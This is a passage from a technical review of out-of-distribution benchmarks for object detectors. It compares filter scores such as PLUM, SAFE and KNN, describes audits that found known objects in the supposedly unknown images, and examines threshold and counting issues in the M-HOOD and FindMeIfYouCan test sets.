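| SAFE | 51.1 / 78.6 | 24.0 / 90.7 | 23.9 / 92.0 | 14.0 / 95.3 |
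| PLUM | 44.2 / 91.5 | 29.3 / 94.5 | 24.4 / 95.1 | 13.9 / 97.5 |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in all four tests, but its own developers ran the comparison and left out methods that rely on large external models. On FPR95 it is about level with SAFE for BDD100K. The half-point gap on COCO is 12 boxes out of 2,382. PLUM still leaves about 540 hallucinations on the 930 COCO images in the PASCAL-VOC test.

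The two measures can rank filters differently. With PASCAL-VOC and COCO, SAFE accepts far fewer OOD boxes than MSP at the 95% setting, but its AUROC is lower. A filter can do well at one cut-off and still have a lower AUROC if it ranks many pairs of boxes in the wrong order.

Small differences between scores from different papers mean little, because the same method can score quite differently in each. For SAFE with BDD100K and COCO, Wilson and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 32.6, averaged over five training runs, while Lee and colleagues got 23.9 from the published network. For KNN with PASCAL-VOC and COCO, the two groups reported 54.5 and 60.3, respectively. Results also depend on the detector. With Deformable DETR, a relative of RT-DETR, and PASCAL-VOC as the ID set, VOS had an AUROC of 54.4 on COCO and 52.8 on OpenImages, barely better than guessing.

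### One threshold for boxes of every size

A cut-off that keeps 95% of ID boxes overall may not keep 95% of the small ones. Lee and colleagues explain why with an artificial example in which half of the boxes are small and half are large. Small ID boxes lie on average 10 units from what counts as typical for the filter, and large ones lie 0 units from it. Unknown objects lie 2 units farther out in both groups, and each group has a spread of 1 unit.

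Keeping 95% of all ID boxes requires a cut-off of 11.28. This cut-off rejects 10% of the small ID boxes and almost none of the large ones. It also accepts almost every large unknown object, because their distances are around 2. FPR95 is 62% and AUROC is 71%. With a separate cut-off for each size, FPR95 falls to 36% and AUROC rises to 92%, although the filter's distances are the same.

Real boxes behave similarly. Lee and colleagues sorted them into eight groups by size (four ranges) and by whether the box touches the edge of the image. They then set one threshold on PLUM's underlying distance so that it rejected 5% of all ID boxes. The share rejected in each group ranged from 0.05% to 20.1% in the PASCAL-VOC test and from 0.0% to 36.6% in the BDD100K test.

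Other filters also discarded ID boxes unevenly across groups. At the 95% setting on BDD100K, the worst-affected group lost 23% of its ID boxes with KNN, 24% with SAFE, 46% with MSP and 67% with VOS. A filter with a nominal loss of 5% can therefore discard most of the correct detections of one kind.

Ranking each box only against others of its size raised the AUROC of the same distance from 74.2 to 91.8 on PASCAL-VOC and cut FPR95 from 80.2 to 40.7. On BDD100K, one group still lost 36.2% of its ID boxes when boxes were grouped by size alone. Lee and colleagues then also separated boxes at the edge of the image, which reduced the highest loss to 5.3%. With the complete PLUM method, the eight groups lost between 0.8% and 7.5% of their ID boxes on PASCAL-VOC and between 2.6% and 5.8% on BDD100K.

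Uneven treatment can also inflate a filter's score. When Deformable DETR ran on the BDD100K test, 2.7% of the ID boxes touched the edge of the image, compared with about a third of the OOD boxes. Knowing only whether each box touched the edge would be enough to reach an AUROC of about 65. When Lee and colleagues removed this clue by ranking boxes within groups, AUROC fell from 95.8 to 94.4. The lower figure is arguably the better guide to how well the filter recognises unknown objects, since an object's class doesn't determine whether it appears at the edge of an image.

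PLUM caught several large boxes on zebras that a single threshold had accepted. It still let through one zebra that closely resembled a horse.

### The object or the source of the picture

The benchmark takes its ID boxes from one dataset and its OOD boxes from another. Datasets differ in camera, composition and typical scenes, so a filter could score well by distinguishing PASCAL-VOC photographs from COCO photographs, regardless of what they show.

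Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023) argued in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop* that existing tests reward this. They trained Faster R-CNN on PASCAL-VOC and tested filters twice, both times with unknown objects from COCO. The ID objects came from PASCAL-VOC in one test, as in the usual benchmark, and from COCO in the other. The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC, both in percent. Max Logit uses the highest raw class score.

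| Filter | ID objects from PASCAL-VOC | ID objects from COCO |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.3 / 78.5 | 81.6 / 74.1 |
| Max Logit | 63.9 / 77.7 | 69.6 / 76.0 |
| VOS | 49.1 / 87.5 | 81.7 / 74.4 |

Lee and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that VOS loses most of its advantage when both kinds of object come from COCO, and the figures support this. VOS beat Max Logit by almost 10 points of AUROC in the usual setup, but with matched sources it was level with MSP and slightly behind Max Logit.

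The reason for the fall is less certain, because the AUROC of VOS changed by just 0.1 points when Lee and colleagues also replaced the PASCAL-VOC boxes with boxes from COCO images. They kept only boxes that matched a labelled object of the right class. Caldarella and colleagues used a different version of Faster R-CNN and a different selection of COCO images, and they may have included incorrect ID boxes that this matching rule would remove. If so, part of the fall they measured could come from harder scenes and poorer boxes rather than from the loss of a clue about which dataset the boxes came from.

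SAFE did much worse in the same check, with its AUROC falling by 28.4 points. If it started near the 78.6 it scored in the main comparison, that would leave it close to guessing. SAFE's small network learned to detect faint noise across whole images, so it may also have responded to differences in how the two datasets were photographed and processed. PLUM's AUROC changed by 0.6 points.

Lee and colleagues also tested filters on empty boxes. For each detection, they placed a box of the same size elsewhere in the same image, where it overlapped no other detection. A filter that responds only to objects should not distinguish such boxes in ID images from those in OOD images, so its AUROC on them should be 50. PLUM stayed within 6 points of that in three of the four tests. With PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages it reached 73.5, so it scored a random empty patch from PASCAL-VOC as more ID-like than one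 from OpenImages almost three times out of four.

Part of PLUM's AUROC of 94.5 in that test therefore probably reflects the source of the image. One cannot subtract this part, because a filter may use the object and its surroundings together. Some of the "empty" patches may also have contained unknown objects that the detector ignored, which would legitimately raise the figure. SAFE was 39 points from 50 in the same test and about 43 points from 50 in both BDD100K tests, so its low FPR95 there warrants more caution than PLUM's.

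Benchmarks for image classifiers have the same weakness. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) points out that even the benchmarks whose makers inspected every image take their OOD images from outside ImageNet, which supplies the ID images. It instead looks for unknown objects in ImageNet's own validation set, where an earlier relabelling project had found that 2,597 of the 50,000 images fitted none of the 1,000 classes.

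## Audits that found known objects in the "unknown" images

The VOS benchmark counts every box on an OOD image as wrong, which is correct only if no such image shows an object of an ID class. In 2025, two groups rechecked the images that Du and colleagues had inspected, one with software and one by eye, and both found ID objects.

### What the two groups found

Wu and colleagues ran a detector trained on OpenImages, with more than 500 categories, over the benchmark's OpenImages pictures. It reported ID objects in 104 of 1,852 pictures (5.62%). Those 104 pictures held 220 ID objects. Du and colleagues had listed 1,761 pictures for this set, and Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

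According to Wu and colleagues, these objects account for 12.75% of the boxes that the PASCAL-VOC detector reported on the set, and 13.77% of those from the BDD100K detector. The "13%" that people quote from their work comes from these figures and is a share of detected objects, not of images. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the earlier conference version, correctly describes it as around 13% of the objects detected. The abstract of the longer paper describes it more loosely as a share of objects in the test sets, which would include unknown objects that never received a box.

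The share of boxes is higher than the share of images partly because a detector readily finds a real person or car but reports nothing on many pictures of unknown things. It is unclear how the paper's single total of 220 applies to both detectors, since a cat, for example, is an ID object for PASCAL-VOC but not for BDD100K.

Montoya and colleagues also checked the COCO images. They first removed every image labelled with an ID class, then inspected the rest one by one for unlabelled objects. For the PASCAL-VOC classes, they found people or parts of people in 106 images, dining tables in 142 and something else in 4. Some of the dining-table images also contain people, so the total is at most 252 images. If the counts refer to the benchmark's two OOD sets for PASCAL-VOC, which together have 2,691 images, then up to 9.4% of those images contain known objects.

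For BDD100K, they removed only images with people, because these overlap with the class "pedestrian". They removed 7 of the 1,880 images in the COCO set and 66 of the 1,761 in the OpenImages set. Hidden people therefore can't have had much effect on published BDD100K scores that use COCO. Hidden objects from other classes may have had more, since Wu and colleagues show examples from the benchmark in which the hidden objects are cars.

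### How a correct detection becomes a hallucination

Suppose an image in the OOD set shows a zebra with a safari car parked behind it. A detector trained on PASCAL-VOC reports "car" with a score of 0.9. The detection is correct, but an evaluator following the benchmark's rule counts it as a hallucination.

Wu and colleagues state the expected size of this error as a lemma. Let G(I) be the set of ID objects hidden in an OOD image I, and let α be the probability that the detector finds any one of them. The expected number of false positives that the hidden objects add is

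α · |G(I)|

If the images contain 220 hidden objects in total and the detector finds each with probability 0.8, an expected 176 correct detections are counted as hallucinations. A better detector therefore scores worse on this test, since the expected number of miscounted detections rises from 110 at a probability of 0.5 to 198 at 0.9.

The lemma leaves out the OOD filter, so it gives an upper limit for a detector that has one. A filter set to accept 95% of ID boxes should also accept about 95% of the hidden ones, which would leave about 167 of the 176.

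The effect on FPR95 follows from the same reasoning. Let p be the share of boxes on OOD images that lie on real ID objects, and let F be the share of the other boxes, the truly false ones, that the filter accepts. Then

measured FPR95 = (1 − p) · F + p · 0.95

Subtracting F gives the inflation:

p · (0.95 − F)

Hidden objects inflate the score more when F is lower, so they distort the scores of good filters most. With p at 12.75%, a filter that accepts 60% of the false boxes appears 4.5 points worse than it is, one that accepts 20% appears 9.6 points worse, and a perfect filter would still score about 12%.

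When Wu and colleagues left out the 104 images, FPR95 fell by 9.85 points for PASCAL-VOC and 5.58 points for BDD100K. They do not name the filter they used. The PASCAL-VOC drop is larger than expected. According to the formula, it requires a filter that accepts only about 18% of the false boxes, but the best PASCAL-VOC filter in their other comparison on OpenImages accepts 45%. This may be because they removed whole images, including any other boxes on them.

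The formula also suggests that some of the best published scores may be close to the limit that the original images allow. On BDD100K with OpenImages, Lee and colleagues report an FPR95 of 13.9% for PLUM and 14.0% for SAFE. If 13.77% of their detector's boxes were also on hidden ID objects, a perfect filter would score 13.1%. The share may well be different for their Faster R-CNN and its threshold, so this is a reason to inspect the accepted boxes rather than to correct the scores.

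Image classification has the same problem, often worse. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the usual OOD test sets for ImageNet. They found ID objects in more than half the images of some sets, but in only 4.9% of those from a set drawn from OpenImages. On one of the worst sets, over 85% of the images counted as a strong filter's false positives contained an ID object.

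### Unknown objects in the ID images

The benchmark's ID images have the opposite fault of containing unknown objects, such as camels and penguins, that nobody labelled because they were not on the list. Wu and colleagues again used a pre-trained detector to estimate how many there were, because labelling nearly 200,000 BDD100K boxes and nearly 20,000 PASCAL-VOC boxes by hand was impractical.

| ID set | Images | Images with an unknown object | ID objects found | Unknown objects found |
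|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 10,000 | 1,652 (16.52%) | 185,945 | 8,129 |
| PASCAL-VOC | 4,952 | 430 (8.69%) | 12,648 | 746 |

These objects matter because the evaluator uses the ID images to set the filter's threshold and counts it as a mistake when the filter rejects a "horse" box on a camel.

Wu and colleagues work through the consequence for a simple filter based on distance. The filter averages the detector's features for all boxes on the ID images to get a centre c, and scores a new box by its distance from c:

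g(b, I) = ‖features of b − c‖

A box counts as OOD if its distance from the centre is τ or more, so one can picture τ as the radius of a ball. To set τ, the evaluator starts with a ball large enough to hold every ID box and shrinks it until 5% of the boxes are outside. The boxes outside count as errors.

Suppose there are 100 boxes, and the eight farthest from the centre lie at distances of 9.8, 9.1, 8.7, 8.2, 7.9, 7.5, 7.2 and 6.8. The evaluator may reject five, so the radius stops at 7.9. Now suppose the boxes at 9.8, 8.7 and 7.5 contain camels, and somebody has labelled them as unknown. Rejecting them is no longer an error, so the radius can shrink to 6.8, where the filter rejects eight boxes, five of them on real ID objects. A false "horse" box on a zebra at 7.0 passes the filter when the radius is 7.9 but not when it is 6.8.

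Unlabelled unknown objects therefore loosen the threshold, and the filter lets more hallucinations through. This happens only with objects that lie far from the centre. A camel whose features closely resemble a horse's lies well inside the ball, so it does not count toward the 5%.

The practical effect of this is uncertain because Wu and colleagues did not measure how it changes FPR95. The 5% allowance is about 10,000 boxes for BDD100K and 1,000 for PASCAL-VOC. In the worst case, the unknown objects in the table could use up most of it, but only if the detector drew a box on nearly every one and the filter placed all those boxes far from the centre. Detectors ignore many unknown objects.

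The direct remedy is to label every unknown object on which the detector might draw a box. Wu and colleagues also suggest a rule that needs less labelling, which is to treat any box away from the labelled objects as OOD. This would make the quality of the existing labels more important, because if an annotator missed a distant car, a correct box on it would be counted as OOD.

### Birds that do not look like birds

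Some ID objects also receive high OOD scores because they are unusual. In PASCAL-VOC, Wu and colleagues found birds with rare shapes or colours that their filters scored as more unfamiliar than most of the truly unknown objects. These birds raise the threshold, as the camels do, because the filter has to accept many of them to reach 95%.

The group removed these untypical objects and recomputed FPR95, with PASCAL-VOC as the ID set and OpenImages as the OOD set. In the table, BAM is a filter the group had developed earlier, and Energy is the energy score without VOS training.

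| Filter | FPR95 with all ID objects | FPR95 without untypical ones |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 53.8% | 44.7% |
| BAM | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| MSP | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Max Logit | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| Energy | 93.1% | 93.0% |

The large gain for KNN comes partly from the procedure itself. Wu and colleagues identified untypical objects with a distance-based method from the paper that introduced KNN, looking for extreme values within each class. This removed many of the objects on which a distance-based filter was bound to do badly. The results for Energy, which uses the class scores, hardly changed.

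Removing the birds may also be unfair. A camel in the ID set is a labelling error, and correcting it brings the test closer to what it is meant to measure. But an odd-looking bird is still a bird, and a detector in use will encounter some. Suppose that 4% of ID objects are untypical and the filter rejects them all. After they are removed from the test, a filter set to accept 95% of ID objects accepts 95% of the remaining 96%, or 91.2% of the original set. FPR95 is lower, but the filter rejects more birds, and the score no longer reflects this.

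Wu and colleagues recommend reporting both figures. The figure with all ID objects is the relevant one for choosing a filter for a real camera. The other helps explain why a filter fails, since it separates problems with rare birds from problems with unknown animals.

### Is a plate of food a dining table?

More than half of the overlap that Montoya and colleagues found comes from one PASCAL-VOC class, "dining table". Many OOD pictures show a laid table on which annotators had labelled only the cutlery, glasses and food. The labels that Montoya and colleagues list as signs of an unlabelled table include fork, pizza, cake and wine glass in COCO, and salad, plate and broccoli in OpenImages.

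A detector that reports "dining table" on a wide view of a set table is right, but people will disagree about the same report on a close-up of a pizza with a strip of wood at the edge. The distinction is hard to draw even in Montoya and colleagues' own lists, where spoon and fork appear both among the labels that overlap with "dining table" and among those that are only similar to it. They settled such cases picture by picture. Without the dining tables, the overlap would be at most 110 images, or 4.1% instead of 9.4%.

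Montoya and colleagues counted hands, ears and beards as "person". This is reasonable for PASCAL-VOC, but for BDD100K it is less obvious that a close-up of a face shows a pedestrian.

The evaluator still has to decide which objects belong to the known classes, and for "dining table" this is no easier than deciding what counts as an unknown object. Hosoya and colleagues had objected that nobody can say what counts as an unknown object. The VOS rule does not require a definition of one, so the benchmark had seemed to avoid such disputes.

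Bitterwolf and colleagues built a test set for ImageNet that excludes any picture that might fit any name of any ID class. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because one ImageNet class has "orangutan" among its names, even though the scientific name listed beside it refers only to the Bornean species. This avoids penalizing filters unfairly, but it may also remove some of the closest look-alikes.

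Wu and colleagues used software, which makes the decisions consistent but not necessarily correct. Their 500-class detector will have missed some small or half-hidden people, which lowers the count, and drawn some false boxes, which raises it. They report no manual check of the 220 objects. The estimates for the ID images call for even more caution because the software had to recognise unknown objects in crowded street scenes, and any it hallucinated would be counted as real.

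### Automating the clean-up

Wu and colleagues nevertheless built a largely automatic pipeline for making new image sets, which they used for test images and for training images alike. It relies on YOLOE, a detector that looks for whatever classes a user names in text. The steps are as follows:

1. The user lists the categories wanted, such as zebra and fox.
2. The software fetches candidate images of those categories from an existing collection.
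3. YOLOE searches each image for the ID classes by name.
4. The software discards the image if YOLOE reports any ID class with a confidence of at least 0.25, or if the existing labels include one.
5. A person can review what is left before export, but this step is optional.

If YOLOE misses an ID object, the object stays in the set. The opposite mistake, detecting an ID object that isn't there, could bias the test in a less visible way. If YOLOE labels the zebra in the photograph a "horse" with a confidence of 0.3, the software discards the image, even though it is the kind that misleads detectors. The remaining images would then be somewhat easier than a random selection of zebra images, and the hallucination counts on them somewhat too low. How often this happens depends on how well YOLOE distinguishes zebras from horses.

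Two years earlier, Bitterwolf and colleagues had made the general point that a test set cannot be both clean and challenging unless people check it. Software that could reliably filter difficult OOD images would already have solved the problem that the images are meant to test. The team inspected all 5,879 of their images themselves.

Both 2025 groups then built new test sets, but the original images are still in use. Lee and colleagues cite both audits and still count every box on the original OOD images as OOD, which keeps their scores comparable with older ones. In *SAM3-O2D2*, Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026) describe the images as having no label overlap with the ID classes, although Montoya and colleagues had found labelled people among them. The SAM3-O2D2 filter accepts a box if a second model, SAM 3, also finds the named class there. If the detector correctly reports a person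 in one of these images and SAM 3 confirms it, the benchmark still records a false positive.

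## Raw counts on a near set and a far set: the M-HOOD benchmark

After their audit of the VOS images, Wu and colleagues built and released new test sets called M-HOOD. One set contains objects that resemble a detector's ID classes, and another contains objects that do not. The score is the number of false boxes the detector reports on each set, so an evaluator can compare the two kinds of object.

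### The images

Each set has 1,000 images from OpenImages V7, sampled from more than 500 categories. Wu and colleagues describe the near images as showing objects "visually and semantically similar" to the training categories. The far images show objects distinctly different from those categories, or backgrounds with no recognisable object. The group screened the images for ID objects with its largely automatic pipeline.

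It is less clear how the group decided which categories were similar. The pipeline starts from a user-supplied list of categories, but the paper gives neither the lists used for these sets nor a measure of similarity. A zebra is plainly near for a PASCAL-VOC detector, which is trained on horses. A wheelbarrow is harder to place for a detector trained on bicycles and cars, as is a vase for one trained on bottles. Another group following the same description could sort such objects differently and get different counts.

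Wu and colleagues did measure closeness in a different experiment, which compared ways of choosing look-alike images for training. They ranked categories with CLIP, a model that turns words and pictures into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity. The same calculation on the test categories would show how wide the gap between near and far is, and whether some far categories are closer to the ID classes than some near ones.

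The paper refers to one near set and one far set, although it tests detectors trained on two different lists of classes. The dataset's page, *M-Hood Dataset*, lists three folders of 1,000 images: a near set for PASCAL-VOC, a near set for BDD100K and a single far set. The two training sets therefore have separate near images but share the far ones.

Because PASCAL-VOC and BDD100K detectors share the far set, its images can't contain objects from either dataset's class list. A photograph of a traffic sign, for example, is excluded because BDD100K has a class for traffic signs, even though PASCAL-VOC doesn't. Detectors trained on different datasets are tested on the same far images but different near images, so a higher near count for one detector may be due to harder images.

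### One box, one error

To score a detector, an evaluator runs it on all the images in a set and discards every box with a confidence below 0.25. Each remaining box adds one to the count, regardless of its label or position, so a "boat" box on an empty sea counts as much as a "horse" box on a zebra. The ideal total is zero if the screening removed every ID object.

Wu and colleagues counted boxes for three detectors before any fine-tuning or filtering. The last three columns follow from their counts.

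| Training set | Detector | Near boxes | Far boxes | Near, per image | Far, per image | Near-to-far ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | YOLOv10 | 946 | 440 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 2.15 |
| PASCAL-VOC | Faster R-CNN | 2,150 | 1,335 | 2.15 | 1.34 | 1.61 |
| PASCAL-VOC | RT-DETR | 2,311 | 1,589 | 2.31 | 1.59 | 1.45 |
| BDD100K | YOLOv10 | 701 | 666 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 2,576 | 1,634 | 2.58 | 1.63 | 1.58 |
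| BDD100K | RT-DETR | 3,145 | 1,220 | 3.15 | 1.22 | 2.58 |

The near count is higher in all six rows, which fits the expectation that look-alikes cause more false boxes. But these rows are weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the three detectors in each half of the table ran on the same images. An unusually misleading batch of near images would have raised all three near counts. If the group used the shared far folder throughout, the table covers only two near sets and one far set.

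For YOLOv10 on BDD100K, the near and far counts differ by 35 boxes, which could easily be chance. If every false box were an independent event, random variation in which images were sampled would give this difference a standard deviation of √(701 + 666), or about 37. In practice, false boxes come in clusters, because one crowded picture can add several, and this makes chance differences larger still. The other five differences range from 506 to 1,925 boxes. Each is at least 11 times its standard deviation by the same calculation, so clustering alone is unlikely to explain them.

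On the same far images, YOLOv10 and Faster R-CNN reported more false boxes when trained on BDD100K than when trained on PASCAL-VOC, while RT-DETR reported fewer. The number of false boxes a detector reports on far images therefore depends on more than the classes it was trained on.

### Three sets of figures for YOLOv10

The counts for YOLOv10 before fine-tuning differ between the conference paper by He and colleagues and the longer paper, and also within the longer paper.

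| Source of the count | PASCAL-VOC near | PASCAL-VOC far | BDD100K near | BDD100K far | BDD100K ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | 991 | 431 | 708 | 641 | 1.10 |
| Longer paper, main results | 946 | 440 | 701 | 666 | 1.05 |
| Longer paper, test of training images | not given | not given | 770 | 574 | 1.34 |

A revision of the image sets may explain part of the change between the two papers. An earlier text of *M-Hood Dataset* lists 1,020 near images for PASCAL-VOC and 1,010 for BDD100K, while the later text lists 1,000 for each. Removing the extra images could have lowered the near counts by 45 for PASCAL-VOC and 7 for BDD100K. It cannot have raised the far counts, and both texts list 1,000 far images. Either the group exchanged some far images, or the detectors or the software changed too.

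The longer paper gives near and far counts of 701 and 666 in one table and 770 and 574 in another, without explaining the difference. A different confidence threshold can't be the whole explanation, because lowering the threshold can only add boxes and raising it can only remove them, whereas the near count is higher in the second table and the far count is lower. Different images or a different copy of the trained network could produce this pattern, but that is a guess.

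In a third passage, on the detector's confidence, Wu and colleagues give starting counts of about 700 on the near set and 640 on the far set. The far count is closer to the conference paper's 641 than to the 666 in the main results, so this passage may be based on the earlier experiments.

Discrepancies of about a tenth hardly matter when a method removes four-fifths of the boxes, as the group's fine-tuning does, but they greatly affect the comparison of near and far objects on road scenes. The main results give counts of 701 and 666, a gap of 35 boxes that could be chance. The gap in the second table is 196, about five times its standard deviation. The counts in the main results are therefore poor evidence that near and far objects are equally troublesome for a road detector.

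### What the totals can bear

A total count of false boxes does not show how many images contain them. Suppose that, on a set of 1,000 images, one detector draws a single false box on each of 700 images and another draws seven on each of 100. Both have a count of 700, but the first makes errors on 70% of the images and the second on 10%. In a picture of sheep shown by Wu and colleagues, YOLOv10 reported several objects, with scores of up to 0.78. "Sheep" is a PASCAL-VOC class, so this must have been the road detector, and the one image added several errors to its total. Reporting the share of images with at least one false box would distinguish many errors on a few images from a few errors on many. This share is the counterpart of the empty images that Montoya and colleagues counted on the VOS benchmark.

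Clusters of boxes also make it harder to compare detector designs. Faster R-CNN can report one zebra as both a horse and a cow, whereas YOLOv10 is trained to give one prediction per object. Some of the difference between 2,150 and 946 may therefore come from extra boxes on the same objects.

A larger problem is that the group applied YOLO's default threshold of 0.25 to all three detectors, although a score of 0.25 does not mean the same thing for each. Faster R-CNN divides a total score of 1 among its classes and the background, whereas YOLOv10 and RT-DETR score each class separately. The Faster R-CNN detectors that Lee and colleagues used worked best on ID images at higher thresholds. If the copies in this test behave similarly, the count includes many boxes that a sensible user of Faster R-CNN would have discarded.

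Wu and colleagues had already removed some of the uncertain detections by discarding every region whose highest score was for background. Since the scores add up to 1, any box this rule removes has a class score below 0.5. An ordinary Faster R-CNN would keep the ones that score between 0.25 and 0.5, so its counts would probably be higher than those in the table.

One can put a limit on the effect of the threshold for YOLOv10. Before fine-tuning, its roughly 700 boxes on near images had an average confidence of 0.46. Assuming that this average covers the counted boxes, none of them scores below 0.25. Let q be the share that score at least 0.7. The average is then at least

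0.7 · q + 0.25 · (1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.45 · q

For this to be no more than 0.46, q can be at most 0.47, so a threshold of 0.7 would leave fewer than 330 of the 700 boxes. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.7 would halve the count without any change to the detector, but it would also lose real objects with scores between those values.

An evaluator could compare detectors fairly by setting each one's threshold so that all of them find the same share of known objects, as Joseph and colleagues did for wilderness impact. Without such a step, the table does not establish that YOLOv10 is less prone to hallucination than RT-DETR. Comparing near and far counts for a single detector is safer because both counts use the same threshold and score scale. The ratio between them could still change with the threshold if near objects tend to receive higher scores than far ones.

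As with A-OSE, a detector that reports nothing gets a perfect score of zero. Wu and colleagues guard against this by tracking mAP on ID images, but dividing all of a detector's scores by five would reduce the hallucination count to zero without changing mAP at its usual near-zero threshold. Recall on ID images, measured at the threshold used for the count, would reveal the lost objects.

The totals also depend on how many objects the images contain. If the near images showed two unknown animals on average and the far images one unknown object, the near count could be twice the far count even though each object was equally likely to trigger a false detection. This possibility can't be ruled out from the raw counts, because nobody labelled the unknown objects. Per-image rates don't help, since they divide by the number of images, not objects.

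The far set also includes scenes without recognisable objects, but the group does not state how many, and the near-to-far ratio depends on that number. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 far images were such scenes, and a detector reported 80 boxes on them and 360 on the other 600 images. The total would be 440, the same as for YOLOv10 on PASCAL-VOC. If all 1,000 images contained objects and the detector reported boxes at the same rate as on those 600, the total would be 600 and the ratio would fall from 2.15 to 1.58. Separate totals for unknown objects and empty scenes would remove this ambiguity.

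### Errors that survive fine-tuning and filtering

After Wu and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv10 and added a KNN filter, 134 false boxes remained on the near images and 60 on the far images in the PASCAL-VOC test. They describe three kinds of remaining false box and give two examples of each. The last column is an inference from the definitions of near and far, not a result from their experiments.

| Kind of error | What the picture showed | What the detector reported | Where it is likelier |
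|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike at a class boundary | White tiger cub | Cat | Near |
| Look-alike at a class boundary | Narrow bench | Chair | Near |
| Misleading context | Monkey on green grass | Bird | Either |
| Misleading context | Offshore drilling platform | Boat | Either |
| Misleading outline | Plant with a bird-like posture | Bird | Far |
| Misleading outline | Bear sculpture in clothes | Person | Far |

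**Class boundaries.** A white tiger cub shares most of its visible features with a cat, and PASCAL-VOC has no separate tiger class from which the detector could learn to tell them apart. Wu and colleagues attribute such errors to classes that are missing from the training set or too coarse. They suggest that detectors may need to represent object parts better and use more flexible or hierarchical categories. With a hierarchy, a detector could report "animal of the cat family" when the evidence doesn't support a more specific label.

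Errors at a class boundary should be most common in the near set, which is meant to collect objects close to those boundaries. People are also most likely to dispute these errors. Someone who reads "cat" broadly could accept a tiger cub, and a narrow bench with a back is similar to a chair. The same difficulty arose in the audits with plates of food and the class "dining table".

The monkey has little in common with a bird, but it sits on the kind of green background that the detector seems to associate with birds. The group suspects a similar cause for the drilling platform, which stands in the sea as boats do. The platform's structure also resembles a ship's, so the background may not be the only cause. To test whether the background caused the monkey's "bird" box, one could cut the monkey out of the picture and place it on a plain floor. If the box disappeared, the green background was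 probably the cause.

A background can mislead the detector regardless of the object in front of it, so these errors could occur in both sets. A monkey is an animal and may well belong with the near objects for PASCAL-VOC. But scenes without recognisable objects are all in the far set, and a "bird" box on bare foliage can hardly come from a resemblance between two species. If context causes many of the far boxes, replacing the far objects with even stranger ones would not lower the count much if the backgrounds stayed the same.

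The plant and the sculpture each have the overall shape of a known object but differ from it in detail. Feathers would distinguish a bird from a plant, and a face would help distinguish a person from a bear. Wu and colleagues conclude that the detector gives more weight to shape than to such details. They add that these objects are difficult for filters that look for unfamiliar appearances, because their shape is familiar.

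Plants and sculptures are unrelated in meaning to birds and people, so this kind of error is more likely in the far set. But their shape brings them closer to the near set, whose description requires similarity in both looks and meaning. A bird-shaped plant is similar only in looks, and the far set's description, "distinctly different", does not make clear whether it belongs there. Whoever chose the categories probably put all plants in one set or the other, regardless of their individual shapes. PASCAL-VOC also has a class for potted plants, so the same picture with a flowerpot in it would not belong in either set.

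The group gives no totals for the three kinds, so the examples don't establish which is most common. The examples also come from boxes that remained after fine-tuning and a KNN filter, and boxes that pass such a filter are likely to have familiar-looking features. The proportions may have been quite different among the 1,386 false boxes that YOLOv10 originally drew on the two PASCAL-VOC test sets.

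We can learn even less about road scenes from the examples, because Wu and colleagues mapped which image regions drove the detections only for PASCAL-VOC. Objects in BDD100K are often too small for clear maps. If context caused most of the road detector's false boxes, that could explain why the near and far counts are as close as 701 and 666, but the far larger gap in the group's other table would then be hard to explain.

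## Matching each box to a labelled unknown object: the FindMeIfYouCan benchmark

An evaluator needs labels for the unknown objects to learn whether detectors misname look-alikes more often per object. Montoya and colleagues used existing COCO and OpenImages labels to build FindMeIfYouCan, a benchmark that records what happens to each labelled unknown object.

### Six sets of images

The benchmark has 7,767 images in six sets.

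| Detector trained on | Distance of the unknown objects | Images from COCO | Images from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | Near | 1,174 | 908 |
| PASCAL-VOC | Far | 938 | 1,179 |
| BDD100K | Farther | 1,873 | 1,695 |

Montoya and colleagues started from the VOS images that remained after their hand audit. For PASCAL-VOC, software put every image with a label from a list of near categories into the near set and the rest into the far set. They then inspected both sets by eye and corrected the assignments. To enlarge the sets, they took candidates from the COCO and OpenImages training images and checked each by hand.

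This is the list of near categories:

| PASCAL-VOC class | Near categories in COCO | Near categories in OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | Zebra | none |
| Cat | none | Jaguar, leopard, cheetah |
| Dog | Bear | Fox |
| Chair | Bench | none |
| Television | Laptop | Laptop, tablet computer |
| Couch | Bed | none |
| Potted plant | Vase | none |
| Person | none | Clothing |
| Dining table | Spoon, fork, carrot, orange, apple, cup, bowl | Zucchini, food, knife |
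| Various | none | Raccoon, harbor seal, hedgehog, otter, sea lion |

Montoya and colleagues did not divide the images left for BDD100K after the audit, because in the original VOS benchmark BDD100K was less similar to its OOD images than PASCAL-VOC was to its own. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for the images, which is close to 1 for images that are alike in CLIP. When they repeated the comparison on the finished sets, the similarities fell into three groups, which they named near, far and farther.

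The comparison supports the order of the sets as wholes but gives little evidence about any single category, because people chose the near list and CLIP only measured the result. CLIP also compares whole pictures, including their style and setting, and a street seen through a windscreen looks little like most holiday photographs. A set can therefore be farther without containing stranger objects. For example, the same zebra photograph could be near for a PASCAL-VOC detector and farther for a BDD100K one.

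### Carrots are near and giraffes are far

Some entries on the near list are hard to defend. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) defines near images for classifiers as ones that look like the training images but differ in meaning, and far images as ones that differ in both. Zebras fit this definition of near because they look like horses, but carrots don't look like dining tables and are on the list because the two appear in the same photographs.

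The benchmark scores objects one at a time, whereas Mukhoti compares images. A close-up of a fork beside a plate does resemble many pictures of laid tables. But if the scene misleads the detector into drawing a "dining table" box over the whole picture, that box has a low IoU with the fork, and the evaluator records the fork as ignored.

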